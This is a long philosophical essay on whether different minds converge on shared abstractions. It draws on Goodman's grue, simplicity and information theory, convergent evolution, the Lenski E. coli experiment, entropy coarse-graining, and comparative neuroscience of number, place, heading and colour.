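Selection could still have favoured green over grue because green is easier to detect. To detect green, an animal needs a pigment that responds to certain wavelengths. To detect grue, it needs that pigment, a way of detecting blue, and a clock that switches from one to the other in 2100. A speaker who uses "grue" can insist that the green detector is the one that changes, because it responds to grue things now and will respond to bleen things later. But the green detector still works without a clock, whatever words we use to describe it. It is therefore physically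 simpler, even though the two definitions are symmetrical. This seems the best answer to Goodman for a defender of premise 3.

A preference for simplicity favours whichever predicate takes less work to apply, whether or not it is the right one. Shininess is much easier to detect than femaleness, so selection led male jewel beetles to look for shininess. This worked until people discarded beer bottles, which the males tried to mate with. How easy a category is to apply also depends on what the animal already has. A bird with an internal calendar for migration would need little extra machinery to use a category that changes with the seasons.

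In *Determining truth conditions in signaling games*, Harms (2010) argues that we should describe an evolving creature's world only by the combinations of stimuli and payoffs that drove its evolution. Otherwise we would be treating our own best science as the target towards which every creature evolves. He concludes that a creature can be justified just by following a strategy that has long worked, but that truth also depends on how things cluster in the wider world. On this account, a beetle that tries to mate with a bottle could be justified but mistaken.

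Quine didn't think that innate standards were always reliable either. *Simple Colours* (2009) begins with his remark that colour is "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles". He thought humans were ingenious enough to replace their innate similarities with the less obvious ones that science discovers. Quine's reply, like Wentworth's reply to Harwood, relies on a general ability that people have and beetles lack.

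### Short descriptions and fast calculations

If ease of use decides between categories, simplicity has more to do with speed than with the length of a description. Kolmogorov complexity measures only length, so a 200-bit program counts as simpler than a 300-bit program even if it takes a thousand years longer to run.

Endress uses the history of astronomy to illustrate the difference. In Ptolemy's system, a planet moves around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle. People now use the word "epicycle" for any clumsy addition to a theory. Endress quotes the historian Lucio Russo, who argues that the method suited its purpose extremely well. Adding circular motions together is equivalent to what mathematicians now call a Fourier series,

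z(t) = a₁e^(iω₁t) + a₂e^(iω₂t) + …,

where z(t) is the planet's position at time t. Each term is one circle, with a size set by a and a speed set by ω. Astronomers could make their predictions more accurate by adding circles, and they did much of their calculating with a ruler and compass, which made circles easy to work with.

If we treat all orbits as circular, a sun-centred description of the earth and the five planets visible to the naked eye needs six circles. An earth-centred description needs eleven, one for the sun and two for each planet, because the earth's own motion reappears in the apparent motion of every planet. The sun-centred description is therefore shorter, but it doesn't make it any faster to calculate where Mars will appear in the sky, because an astronomer has to combine two circles in either system.

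With real orbits, the shorter theory can even be slower. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and one set of laws covers them all. But to find a planet's position on a given date, one has to solve

M = E − e sin E

for the angle E, where M increases steadily with time and e measures how elongated the ellipse is. No ordinary formula gives E, so one has to approach it by repeated approximation. One large off-centre circle and one small circle that turns twice as fast give a position directly, and they match Kepler's ellipse for Mars to within 1 per cent of the orbit's size. Someone who only wanted to know where Mars would be next month might reasonably prefer the circles. Someone who wanted to predict the orbits of undiscovered planets would need Kepler, because the circles for Mars are no help with any other planet.

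Different systems are fast at different calculations. Endress observes that people find long division hard while computers do it easily, whereas people can easily imagine an object rotating in three dimensions, which takes a computer considerable processing power. People also notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than that it consists of two identical shapes side by side, although producing the symmetrical figure takes the extra step of flipping the copy.

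What counts as simple can also differ between species. In one set of experiments, human adults heard made-up words in which some sounds repeated in a regular pattern. They learned the pattern when the vowels followed it but not when the consonants did. Rats learned both versions equally well. The rule is the same in both versions, so its formal complexity can't explain why only the humans found one harder.

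When people do prefer simpler explanations, they seem to count only the unexplained causes rather than all the causes. Endress describes a study in which people had to explain why a patient was losing weight and felt tired. One explanation was that the patient had a poor appetite and insomnia, which are two unexplained causes. Another was that depression had caused both the poor appetite and the insomnia, which makes three causes but leaves only the depression unexplained. People preferred the explanation with depression. Endress suggests that this may be because a single underlying cause groups the facts together and makes them easier to remember. If so, a mind with a different kind of memory might count differently.

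### One preference with different effects

Two minds could measure simplicity the same way and still reach different results, because they apply the measure to different representations. Culbertson and Kirby find this even within human language. They argue that a single general preference for simplicity helps explain several features of the world's languages, but that its effect depends on what people use language for and which categories they already have.

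Their broadest example is that people build the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its parts. In simulated chains of learners, a preference for short grammars gradually turns random labels into systematic combinations. But a language with one word for everything would be even simpler, and most simulations exclude that outcome by design. In the first laboratory experiment of this kind, people learned an invented language from one another but didn't have to communicate with it, and the languages quickly came to use the same words for many meanings. Later work found that systematic combinations emerged only when people both learned the language and had to use it with a partner. The preference for simplicity therefore has opposite effects on vocabulary depending on whether the words have to be useful.

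How simple a word-order pattern is depends on the categories a learner has. In languages with prepositions, such as "in Paris", the possessor nearly always follows the noun, as in "the house of John". In languages that put "in" after "Paris", the possessor nearly always comes before the noun. A learner who classified words only as nouns and non-nouns would find this untidy, because the noun comes last in "in Paris" but "house" comes before "John". A learner with the concept of a head, the word that determines what kind of phrase it belongs to, could describe the pattern with a single rule, because "in" and "house" are both heads and come before "Paris" and "John".

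Linguists disagree about whether "head" is the right concept. One survey of the world's languages found that the order of verb and object correlates with the order of preposition and noun, but not with the order of noun and adjective, even though all three pairs contain a head. Culbertson and Kirby conclude that identifying the simplest grammars requires a theory of how people represent them.

The strength of the preference also varies. Learners tend to replace unpredictable variation with a consistent rule, and one study found that they did so more strongly with words than with non-linguistic material. This could reflect their experience, since people expect coin tosses to vary but languages to follow consistent rules. If the preference can vary this much within one species, a shared preference for simplicity is weak evidence that different species will share abstractions.

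### Whether information theory avoids the choice

Similar disagreements arose in the 2026 discussion of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which describes concepts as clusters in "thingspace", an imaginary space whose dimensions are the features of things. A commenter objected that whether things form a cluster depends on the dimensions. The commenter's example was colour, which can be recorded as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) or as hue, saturation and lightness (HSL). Three greys that look identical can have almost the same RGB values but hues a third of the colour circle apart, because one contains a trace more red, another more green and the third more blue. The commenter concluded that natural abstractions require a natural space, and that different minds might form similar clusters only because they happen to use similar spaces.

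Another participant replied that research on natural abstractions usually uses information theory to avoid favouring any one set of dimensions. He showed a scatter of dots that he had drawn from two overlapping groups and then distorted smoothly and reversibly. The dots no longer formed clusters, but he argued that the shortest rule describing them would still include two groups. He also argued that almost any reversible change of dimensions would preserve the concept.

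He is right that such a change doesn't destroy the distinction between the groups, but it can remove any sign that the distinction matters. Suppose a lake has equal numbers of two species of duck, with beaks about 4 and 8 centimetres long. A chart of beak lengths has two humps. Now replace each duck's beak length with its rank, as a percentage of all the ducks. This is reversible, since each rank corresponds to a length, but the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The two species are still the ducks ranked below 50 and those ranked above it, but nothing in the distribution makes 50 more special than 30. The shortest rule for the ranks is that they are evenly spread, so appealing to the shortest rule brings back the problem of choosing a language.

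Information theory offers a better answer if we also measure the ducks' wings. If each species has its own range of wing lengths, every duck with a beak rank below 50 also has a wing rank below 50. The two measurements share one bit of information if nothing but species connects them. Reversible changes to either measurement on its own make no difference, because

I(f(X); g(Y)) = I(X; Y)

whenever f and g are reversible. Species is then a natural latent of the kind that Wentworth and Lorell describe, whether we record lengths or ranks.

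But the result still depends on the choice of variables, as it did with the two particles and their centre of mass. Someone might instead record each duck's beak length and how its wings rank among ducks with the same beak length, which is a reasonable way to check whether a duck has long wings for its beak. These two measurements share no information, because the wing ranks are spread evenly at every beak length, so a search for shared information would miss the two species.

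## What shared abstractions would show

Suppose two birdwatchers who have never met divide the ducks on a lake into the same two species. One might infer from their agreement that the two species really exist. Wentworth's research programme relies on a similar inference. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, he proposes to look inside trained networks to learn about natural abstractions in the world.

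But the birdwatchers could agree for at least four reasons. One is structure in the world. The ducks may fall into two groups that differ in their beaks, wings and calls, so anyone who studied them for long enough would notice. Another is similar pressures. If both birdwatchers hunt, and only the ducks with long beaks taste good, they have a reason to sort ducks by beak length, which a vegetarian might not do. A third is common ancestry or design, since both have human eyes, which pick up some differences in colour and miss others. A fourth is communication, since both may have learned from the same field guide.

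Several of these explanations can be true together. Communication can explain why people agree on a concept without explaining why anyone has it. Birdwatchers may divide ducks the same way because they learned from the same field guide, but its author had to get the division from somewhere. And if a hundred birdwatchers all learned from one guide, their agreement provides little more evidence about the ducks than its author did.

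In *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* (2023), Wentworth compares shared concepts to crabs, whose body shape has evolved several times. A biologist who thinks all crabs inherited their shape from one ancestor won't find the similarity surprising, but will need another explanation once genetic evidence shows that the lineages are separate. Wentworth argues that the agreement between people's concepts also needs explaining, because calling concepts subjective only explains why they differ. He doesn't think communication can explain most of the agreement, since babies need so few examples to learn a word. People's common ancestry could still explain it, though.

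A commenter on his post pointed out that people sometimes converge by matching one another's ideas rather than the world. For example, nothing about ducks favours the sound "duck", but English speakers have to use the same sound as one another. If they all gradually changed it, the word would work just as well. So agreement that comes only from communication can drift while the world stays the same.

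### Sharks, dolphins and aliens

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague published on LessWrong on 15 May 2026, emphasises similar pressures. Its main analogy is convergent evolution, which Kulveit and Rose Hadshar also used in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (2023). Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct reptiles) have very similar bodies, although their ancestors looked nothing alike. All needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and water resists most shapes too much for that. Kulveit expects learners to converge on an abstraction when they have similar data, selection pressures and goals, and a limited range of possible solutions.

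Learners can meet these conditions to different degrees, so Kulveit expects different amounts of convergence. He imagines aliens landing on Earth.

| What the aliens have in common with us | Abstractions we should expect them to share |
|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causes |
| A similar size and similar surroundings as well | Solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools, obstacles |
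| Knowledge of Earth or of human data as well | Apples, chairs, money, promises |

The last row mixes two explanations, convergence and communication. Aliens could form the concept of an apple by examining apples, but they could learn about promises only from creatures that make them, so sharing our concept of a promise may be a sign of communication rather than convergence.

Kulveit also warns that convergence can be real and still be "contingent and fragile". Two categories may match in every familiar case but differ in unfamiliar ones, as he thinks happens with image classifiers. In a simpler example, a male jewel beetle and an entomologist would once have picked out the same objects as female beetles, although they were using different categories. Then people left beer bottles in the bush, and male beetles mistook them for females. Kulveit worries that a language model's concept of goodness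 might likewise match ours in ordinary situations but fail when someone relies on it in extreme ones.

### Whether the pressures are universal

A commenter on the post doubted that the new hypothesis differs much from the old one. The commenter suggested that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, and that nearly every mind faces both. If these pressures are enough to produce an abstraction, then learners under similar pressures share only the abstractions that all learners share. If convergence requires further shared pressures, the hypothesis becomes weaker and less interesting. Another participant similarly argued that the repeated evolution of wings and the physical laws of flight are two aspects of the same phenomenon.

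Similar pressures can't fully explain shared abstractions without structure in the world. A dolphin's shape works only because of how water behaves. But jellyfish live in the same water, under the same physical laws, and also have to save energy, and they look nothing like dolphins because they don't chase fast prey. Similarly, creatures that all need to predict well may need to predict different things. In Harwood's pixel game, both players were under exactly the same pressure to be efficient, yet their categories were statistically independent.

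The objection therefore holds only for abstractions that almost every task requires. The position of a solid object is a good candidate, because a creature needs it to catch, avoid or hide behind the object. Ripeness is a worse one, since it matters mainly to creatures that eat or study fruit. For any particular abstraction, the useful question is how much a system must have in common with us before it will learn it.

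The same commenter guessed that our concept of "good" would require a lot. Someone else suggested that moral ideas are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated primates, so all human cultures might share them while intelligent social insects would not. A third participant replied that moral instincts are different from moral concepts. People are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, but they have concepts of both. This distinction seems important because an intelligent insect might learn our concept of fairness to predict us, as humans learned the honeybee's dance, without caring about being fair.

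### Squid and the tape of life

Similar pressures may also produce different results because lineages start from different places. Squid are fast marine predators too, but they have no spine and took a different form. Kulveit points out that the shark's form depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Biologists call this dependence contingency. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* explains that a contingent event may simply be unlikely, or it may be quite likely once something else has happened. The shark's shape is contingent in the second sense, and abstractions can be too. For example, any species that multiplies whole numbers might discover primes, but it would first have to learn to count.

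Whether squid and sharks have converged depends on which features one compares and in how much detail. Both are streamlined and have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina. The title of *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports a similar pattern in viruses, whose history affected their genes but not their observable traits. Two minds could likewise use the same abstraction but store it in different ways.

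Biologists have long disagreed about how much such histories matter. Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that if we could replay "life's tape" from some point in the distant past, evolution would take a radically different path. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that evolution is largely predictable. *Evolution* (2010) includes among its examples the flagellum, a whip-like tail whose tiny motor evolved independently in bacteria and archaea. Jonathan Losos studies Caribbean lizards called anoles, which separately evolved similar legs and tails to suit similar habitats. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, he says nature contains many cases where convergence happened and many where it did not. He thinks biologists should stop listing more of each and ask what explains the difference.

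### Twelve populations of bacteria

An experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 provides part of an answer. He started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor, and researchers have kept them going, with some interruptions, by transferring them to fresh broth every day. The broth contains glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. A cell that could eat citrate would have a large food supply to itself.

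In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported that one population had evolved the ability to use citrate after about 31,500 generations. The researchers had frozen samples at different times, so they could thaw the bacteria and let them evolve again. Citrate use reappeared in only a few of these replays, and never in bacteria from before generation 20,000. Some earlier change seemed to have made it more likely to evolve.

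The key mutation switches on a gene that lets the cell take in citrate. To investigate what had changed, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted an equivalent mutation into older strains and grew each altered strain in competition with an unaltered version of itself. The mutation gave an advantage of about 2 per cent in the strain where it first arose. It also seemed to help the original ancestor, by about 1 per cent, although this is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. So the first step towards eating citrate was probably slightly beneficial in all twelve populations from the beginning.

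But when Leon and colleagues tested 23 strains from later in the same population's history, the change was harmful in 11 of them, and in five it reduced fitness by more than 20 per cent. They explain this by competition. Early on, many other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more. If two equally rare mutants multiply 2 per cent and 10 per cent faster per generation than their neighbours, the second will be about 1,900 times as common as the first after 100 generations. The first citrate eaters could use only a small part of the citrate, so they had to survive until further mutations improved the ability. Some of the mutations that won in the meantime made citrate use harmful. Later mutations restored the benefit, and by then adaptation had slowed enough for a slight advantage to matter.

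All twelve populations had the same ancestor, food and selection pressures. Yet after 30 years and more than 60,000 generations, only one could live on citrate in air. A biologist who had seen just the other eleven might have concluded from their agreement that *E. coli* could never evolve this ability. Shared abstractions could mislead us in the same way, because systems may all share abstractions that selection easily produces and miss better ones.

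Minds can get stuck like this too. A medieval merchant who was quick with Roman numerals and an abacus would have been slower for weeks after switching to Arabic numerals. A process that kept only the fastest methods each day would never have kept the new numerals. Merchants did switch, because people, unlike natural selection, can accept a temporary loss for a gain they expect later.

The review *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) concludes that laboratory replays of evolution often give repeatable results, at least when comparing which genes changed rather than the exact mutations. It also finds that the differences lineages have accumulated affect how repeatable their evolution is. This may be one reason anoles converged so well, since they started out much more alike than sharks and squid. Common ancestry can therefore make independent convergence more likely,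 even though it is also an alternative explanation for similarity.

### What competition does to categories

According to premise 4, competing systems face the same demands. Competition itself can make this more or less true.

Minds with opposed goals can come to share categories when they have to predict each other. A hawk, for example, has no use for burrows, but it may hunt a rabbit that always runs for the nearer of two. A hawk that ignores the burrows might guess the rabbit's direction correctly half the time, while one that tracks which burrow is nearer will always be right. Selection would therefore favour hawks with a category that comes from the rabbit's needs.

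But once the hawk has the category, the rabbit does better by being unpredictable. If the rabbit can reach either burrow in time and chooses at random, the hawk gains nothing from knowing which is nearer. The rabbit could also choose by a cue the hawk can't detect, such as a faint smell, in which case competition favours a category that only the rabbit has.

Competition for food can also lead animals in the same place to take up different tasks, which require different categories. Suppose an island's plants drop 100 units of small seeds and 60 units of large seeds every day. Two birds that both eat small seeds get 50 units each. If one switches to large seeds, it gets 60 and leaves 100 for the other. The bird that switched now has to distinguish the large seeds it can crack from those it can't, a distinction that is useless to its rival.

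Lenski used little glucose in his experiment partly to make divisions like this less likely. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) describes one that evolved anyway, after bacteria in the experiment evolved the ability to feed on citrate. In cross-feeding, one strain lives partly on substances that another releases, so each strain becomes part of the other's environment.

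McDougall's example of competition was pressure to compute efficiently. That pressure remains when rivals divide up a food supply, but it mainly limits how much information each can store. Two birds with equally small brains, one cracking large seeds and the other collecting small ones, would still do best to store different information.

### Whether physics depends on the observer

The case for structure in the world seems strongest for a gas, where Wentworth argues that a few quantities summarise everything anyone could predict. Stakenborg disputes even this in *An Ontology of Representations* (2026). Physicists derive quantities such as entropy by coarse-graining, which means treating many detailed states as one. Stakenborg argues that the physics doesn't determine how to do this, so different observers could end up with different quantities.

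Her main example is Boltzmann's formula for entropy,

S = k log W,

where W is the number of detailed states that look the same on the large scale and k is a constant. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many detailed states. To get a finite number, one has to divide the possibilities into small cells and count those. Nothing in classical physics determines the size of the cells, so the entropy has no unique value.

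This particular choice is harmless because it doesn't affect changes in entropy. A gas of N molecules needs 6N numbers to describe it, so halving the width of every cell multiplies W by 2⁶ᴺ. For one mole of gas, this adds about 35 joules per kelvin to the entropy, but it adds the same amount before and after any change to the gas. If the gas expands to twice its volume at a constant temperature, its entropy rises by 5.8 joules per kelvin whichever cells we use. Two physicists who chose different cells would differ only in where they measured entropy from, like two surveyors who measured a hill's height from sea level and from the valley floor.

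Choosing which differences to ignore has larger effects. Suppose a box has half a mole of one argon isotope on the left of a partition and half a mole of another on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition. An observer who can't tell the isotopes apart finds no change. For an observer who can, the gases have mixed and the entropy has risen by 5.8 joules per kelvin. With suitable membranes, she could have used the mixing to do up to 1,700 joules of work at room temperature.

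Stakenborg is therefore right that coarse-graining depends partly on the observer, but the observer doesn't decide its consequences. Whether she can extract the work depends on whether she has suitable membranes, not on how she defines entropy or what she believed before. This is close to what Wentworth conceded to Soto, that senses and instruments affect which distinctions an observer can track.

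She also objects that temperature has no single basis, because it involves moving molecules in a gas but something quite different in light. This objection seems weaker, because temperature predicts which way heat will flow between two things whatever they are made of, and working for such different materials makes an abstraction look more natural.

Stakenborg's argument is stronger against the evidence for convergence than against the physics. She accepts that artificial networks converge, but points out that people supplied their data. Engineers designed cameras to record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and photographers pointed them at things people found interesting. Two networks that learn from such pictures may agree because the pictures reflect the same human vision and interests.

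### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

To find out why two systems agree, one can check whether systems with less in common also agree.

| If agreement persists between systems with | It is harder to explain by |
|---|---|
| No contact, and no teachers or data in common | Communication |
| Distant ancestors or unrelated designs | Common ancestry or design |
| Different goals and different resource limits | Similar pressures |

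Distant lineages are the easiest to find. *Jan's Shortform* lists research on neurons that respond to lines at particular angles in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. The last common ancestor of flies and macaques lived more than 500 million years ago, but the two still share some genes that control eye development, so even they are not wholly independent. The differences between crabs suggest also comparing circuits, because two animals that produce the same response with quite different circuits are less likely to have inherited it.

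Comparing minds that rely on different senses also helps rule out a quirk of one sense as the cause of a shared abstraction. Suppose a bat that relies on echoes and a monkey that relies on sight both treat a branch as one solid object. Their agreement suggests that light and sound both carry information about the branch, as the redundancy condition for natural latents would lead us to expect. But both animals need to land on branches, so similar selection pressures could also explain the agreement. A camera and an eye are a poor pair for this test because people built the camera to match the eye.

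To rule out similar pressures as the cause of shared abstractions, one needs to compare systems with different goals, and disagreement between them can be as informative as agreement. *Convergence of abstractions* notes that people share concepts such as "cat" and "pain" but disagree about where blue ends and green begins, and raises the question of when such differences are errors and when they come from different goals. One test is to let the two sides pool their evidence. If they then agree, at least one of them was probably missing something. If they still disagree but each does well at its own tasks, different goals are a better explanation. With people, Wentworth recommends asking for examples of a concept rather than a definition, because people describe their own concepts badly.

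Experimenters can also keep the learners the same and change the world. Perfors and Navarro did this on a small scale with their squares, and people's categories followed whichever gap was present. People in every group had the same kind of brain and the same task, so neither ancestry nor pressures could explain why the groups' categories differed. A category that appeared even in the groups whose squares gave no reason for it would have pointed to something the learners brought with them.

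Novel conditions test whether two systems share an abstraction or only agree about familiar cases. Suppose that before there were any bottles, one in 10,000 shiny brown objects in the bush was not a female beetle. Someone who compared a male beetle's choices with an entomologist's on 1,000 such objects would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of finding a disagreement, but a single bottle would have revealed one. Researchers should then give both systems more experience of the new conditions. If the systems come to agree again without copying each other, both are probably tracking something in the world that matters to their tasks. If they still disagree, either one of them has stopped learning or their earlier agreement depended on the cases they happened to meet.

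## Evidence from animals and human cultures

Comparing birds and mammals is one of the better ways to tell convergence from inheritance. Their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago. *Evolution of cognitive and neural solutions enabling numerosity judgements* (Nieder, 2017) describes it as a reptile-like animal of modest intelligence. Mammals have since evolved a layered cortex, while birds do their most complex processing in clusters of cells that grow from a different part of the embryonic brain. If a crow and a monkey have the same abstraction, they may well have reached it separately.

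### Number in crows and monkeys

Andreas Nieder's laboratory at the University of Tübingen trained crows and monkeys on nearly the same task. The animal sees a set of dots, waits a second, and then sees another set. It earns a reward by responding only if both sets have the same number of dots. *Neurons selective to the number of visual items in the corvid songbird* (Ditz and Nieder, 2015) reports that two crows, tested with one to five dots, were right 74 and 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The dots varied in size and position. In some displays their total area or circumference stayed constant, so the crows couldn't succeed by judging how much of the screen the dots covered.

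Ditz and Nieder recorded from 499 neurons in a part of the crow's brain that combines information from the senses and helps to control action. Of these, 98 responded to the number of dots regardless of how the dots looked. Each fired most for one preferred number and less for numbers further from it. When the crows made mistakes, the neurons' response to their preferred number fell to 71 per cent of its usual strength, which suggests that the crows rely on these neurons. In monkeys, about 20 to 30 per cent of the neurons in two areas of the cortex respond to number in the same way.

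In both species, accuracy also depends on the ratio between the numbers, so an animal that can just distinguish 4 dots from 6 can just distinguish 8 from 12. The Weber fraction, which is the smallest noticeable difference divided by the number shown, was 0.51 and 0.47 for the two crows, 0.60 and 0.51 for two monkeys, and 0.55 on average for people who were prevented from counting. The close match partly reflects the choice of test, since the same crows had fractions of 1.12 and 1.51 when the numbers were spread out between 4 and 30. The dependence on ratios is therefore better evidence of a common abstraction than the similarity of the fractions.

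Nieder emphasises that neurons in both species space numbers logarithmically, so that 2 is as far from 4 as 10 is from 20. The evidence that crows' neurons follow that exact formula is thin. Bell curves fitted their responses with an average score of 0.78 on a logarithmic scale and 0.75 on an ordinary one, but a cube-root scale also scored 0.78. The neurons do squeeze large numbers together, and Nieder has a plausible explanation. An animal needs to know whether it faces one opponent or two, but should run from 20 as fast as from 40. The number of opponents is a fact about the world, but if Nieder is right, the squeezing comes from similar pressures on both species.

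Neither communication nor training can explain the agreement. Wagener, Loconsole and colleagues (2018), in *Neurons in the Endbrain of Numerically Naive Crows Spontaneously Encode Visual Numerosity*, found neurons that encode number in crows that nobody had taught to judge number. Shared eyesight explains only part of the agreement, because monkeys that have seen two shapes and heard two sounds can pick out a display of four dots. Crows can also judge the number of dots that appear one after another, and *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity in the crow* describes neural activity that represents number whether the dots appear in sequence or all at once.

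Inheritance is harder to rule out. Ditz and Nieder acknowledge that a basic brain circuit in the common ancestor may have made these neurons likely to develop in both lineages. Fish, amphibians and insects can also judge number, so the ability may have evolved many times, or it may be very old.

Birds and mammals also locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, but Nieder notes that their brains make the comparison in fundamentally different ways. Sound direction is therefore a better example of convergence than number in one respect, because the difference makes it less likely that they inherited their solution from a common ancestor. The number neurons of birds and mammals closely resemble each other, as one would expect if both had inherited them.

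The evidence on number also comes from few animals and, for crows, mostly from one laboratory. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, recorded neural activity in pigeons during a similar task. Their study adds a second research group but not a third lineage, because pigeons and crows share a much more recent ancestor with each other than either does with monkeys.

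### Maps of space

Rats have neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Together, these place cells indicate where the rat is. Payne, Lynch and Aronov (2021), in *Neural representations of space in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, looked for place cells in the tufted titmouse, a small bird that hides seeds and finds them again months later. They found them, and the cells were most common at the end of the hippocampus that corresponds to where rodents have most of theirs. Payne adds that in a bird that doesn't store food, fewer neurons responded to location and their firing was less informative.

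Ben-Yishay, Krivoruchko and colleagues (2021), in *Directional tuning in the hippocampal formation of birds*, chose the Japanese quail, which forages on the ground over small areas much as rodents do, to see whether animals with similar habits have similar neurons. They tested 938 neurons from sessions in which a quail had explored more than half of its arena, and 19 qualified as place cells. About nine would be expected by chance, and most of the 19 did not fire in a single clear location.

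The bird that forages most like a rat seems to lack place cells, while a bird that must remember thousands of hiding places has them. Similar pressures may still explain this if the one that matters is the need to remember many exact locations. But homing pigeons are excellent navigators, and according to *Neural Substrates of Homing Pigeon Spatial Navigation*, true place cells make up only 7.5 per cent of their location cells. Researchers may have missed some because they have made few recordings in the layers most likely to contain them.

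The hippocampus develops from the same ancestral structure in birds and mammals, so inheritance is a serious alternative explanation. *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus* reviews findings from titmice, zebra finches and barn owls, and suggests that the mechanism is ancestral. If so, rats and titmice kept an old way of representing location rather than evolving it separately, and quails may have lost it.

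The details of the code have diverged between rats and titmice. In rats, a region next to the hippocampus contains grid cells, each of which fires at many places that form a regular lattice. The preprint *An entorhinal-like region in food-caching birds* (Applegate, Gutnichenko and colleagues, 2023) describes recordings from the corresponding region in titmice. About a fifth of the 405 location-sensitive neurons fired near the arena's walls, as border cells do in mammals, and 64 per cent fired at more than one place. None passed the standard test for a lattice. An observer could presumably work out the animal's position from either pattern, and if so, the two species represent the same abstraction in different codes.

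### Heading in quails and flies

Although the quails had no clear place cells, 260 of the 2,316 recorded neurons fired most when the bird's head pointed in a particular direction. The preferred directions stayed the same wherever the quail stood and however fast it walked. In some sessions, Ben-Yishay and colleagues switched a light from one side of the arena to the other, and the preferred directions turned by an average of 170 degrees. The neurons therefore encoded direction relative to the surroundings. Their tuning was broad, at about 130 degrees. Such cells were much more common in the rat recordings used for comparison, but those recordings came from brain areas known for them.

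Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found a similar compass in the fruit fly in 2015. They fixed a fly's head in place, let it walk on a floating ball surrounded by a display, and watched the activity in a ring-shaped structure in its brain. One patch of the ring was active at a time, and it moved round the ring by an amount corresponding to the fly's turn. The patch followed a landmark when there was one and continued to track turns in darkness.

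Insects and vertebrates separated around 550 million years ago, and a fly's brain is organised very differently from a rat's or a quail's. Some biologists argue that the fly's structure and certain parts of the vertebrate brain descend from a common precursor, so the comparison may not be fully independent. But it is much closer to independent than a comparison between birds and mammals.

Animals agree on tracking heading because they share the problem of finding their way back. An animal that has walked 10 metres north and then 10 metres east can return in a straight line of about 14 metres, but only if it has combined the distance of each step with its direction. The structure of the world makes a single angle enough to specify that direction. Tracking this angle is useful to nearly every animal that has to return to a place it has left, but not to an adult barnacle, which stays fixed to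 a rock.

### What a bee sees in a flower

Bees and people both have three kinds of colour receptor, but a bee's respond most strongly to ultraviolet, blue and green light, and a bee can hardly see red. Many flowers that look plain yellow to a person have a dark centre to a bee, because the inner petals absorb ultraviolet.

Suppose a meadow has four kinds of flower that differ only in whether they reflect red light and whether they reflect ultraviolet, one for each combination. A person sorts them into two groups by red, and a bee sorts them into two by ultraviolet. Knowing which group the person put a flower in doesn't help predict where the bee put it.

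According to *Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth claims that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. For colours as animals see them, "different cuts" seems a better description than "subsets". The full spectrum of reflected light could count as the common stock, but a receptor blends wavelengths rather than picking one out. It adds up light over a broad range, with more weight on some wavelengths than on others, and a bee's green receptor uses different weights from a person's. As with the mixtures of a gear's speed and temperature, neither signal can be calculated from the other.

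Bees and humans may still group flowers in the same way. If each plant species in a meadow has its own ultraviolet pattern, shape and visible colour, a bee learning where to find nectar and a child learning plant names could sort the plants identically by different cues. The bee would ignore grasses, which offer it no nectar, so its categories would be a subset of a botanist's. Differences in the senses therefore affect agreement less for kinds of object that differ in many ways than for a quality that only one sense detects.

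### Colour words

Human languages divide colours differently although their speakers have nearly the same eyes. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has one word for most greens and blues. In the late 1970s, linguists working on the World Color Survey asked about 25 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages to name 330 coloured chips. The languages had different numbers of colour words, but their categories tended to centre on similar colours.

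Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, tested whether the information bottleneck could account for both the variety and the similarity. In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener uses the word to reconstruct the colour. More informative words require a more complex vocabulary, and β again sets the trade-off. For the surveyed languages and English, the quantity that the bottleneck minimises was on average only about 0.18 bits above its lowest possible value. The best-fitting values of β averaged 1.03, and small differences in β accounted for much of the variation between languages.

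This is good evidence that colour vocabularies are efficient, but efficiency doesn't single out one vocabulary, because each β has its own best system. Other systems also come close to the limit, and Emil Carlsson, Devdatt Dubhashi and Terry Regier have since shown that artificial naming systems can be highly efficient while looking quite unlike human ones. In their simulations, neural networks developed efficient, human-like colour naming when they both learned from earlier networks and used the words to communicate. Learning alone or communication alone worked less well. Laboratory studies of iterated learning also found that communication plays this role.

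Zaslavsky and several colleagues later studied how colour naming changed in Nafaanra, a language spoken in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. It had three main colour words in 1978 and more by 2018, and they found that it was close to the limit of efficiency on both dates. Their simulations suggested that random drift between plausible colour systems would probably not have kept it so efficient. Since the two systems were quite different, the result is again stronger evidence of pressure towards efficiency than towards any particular set of categories.

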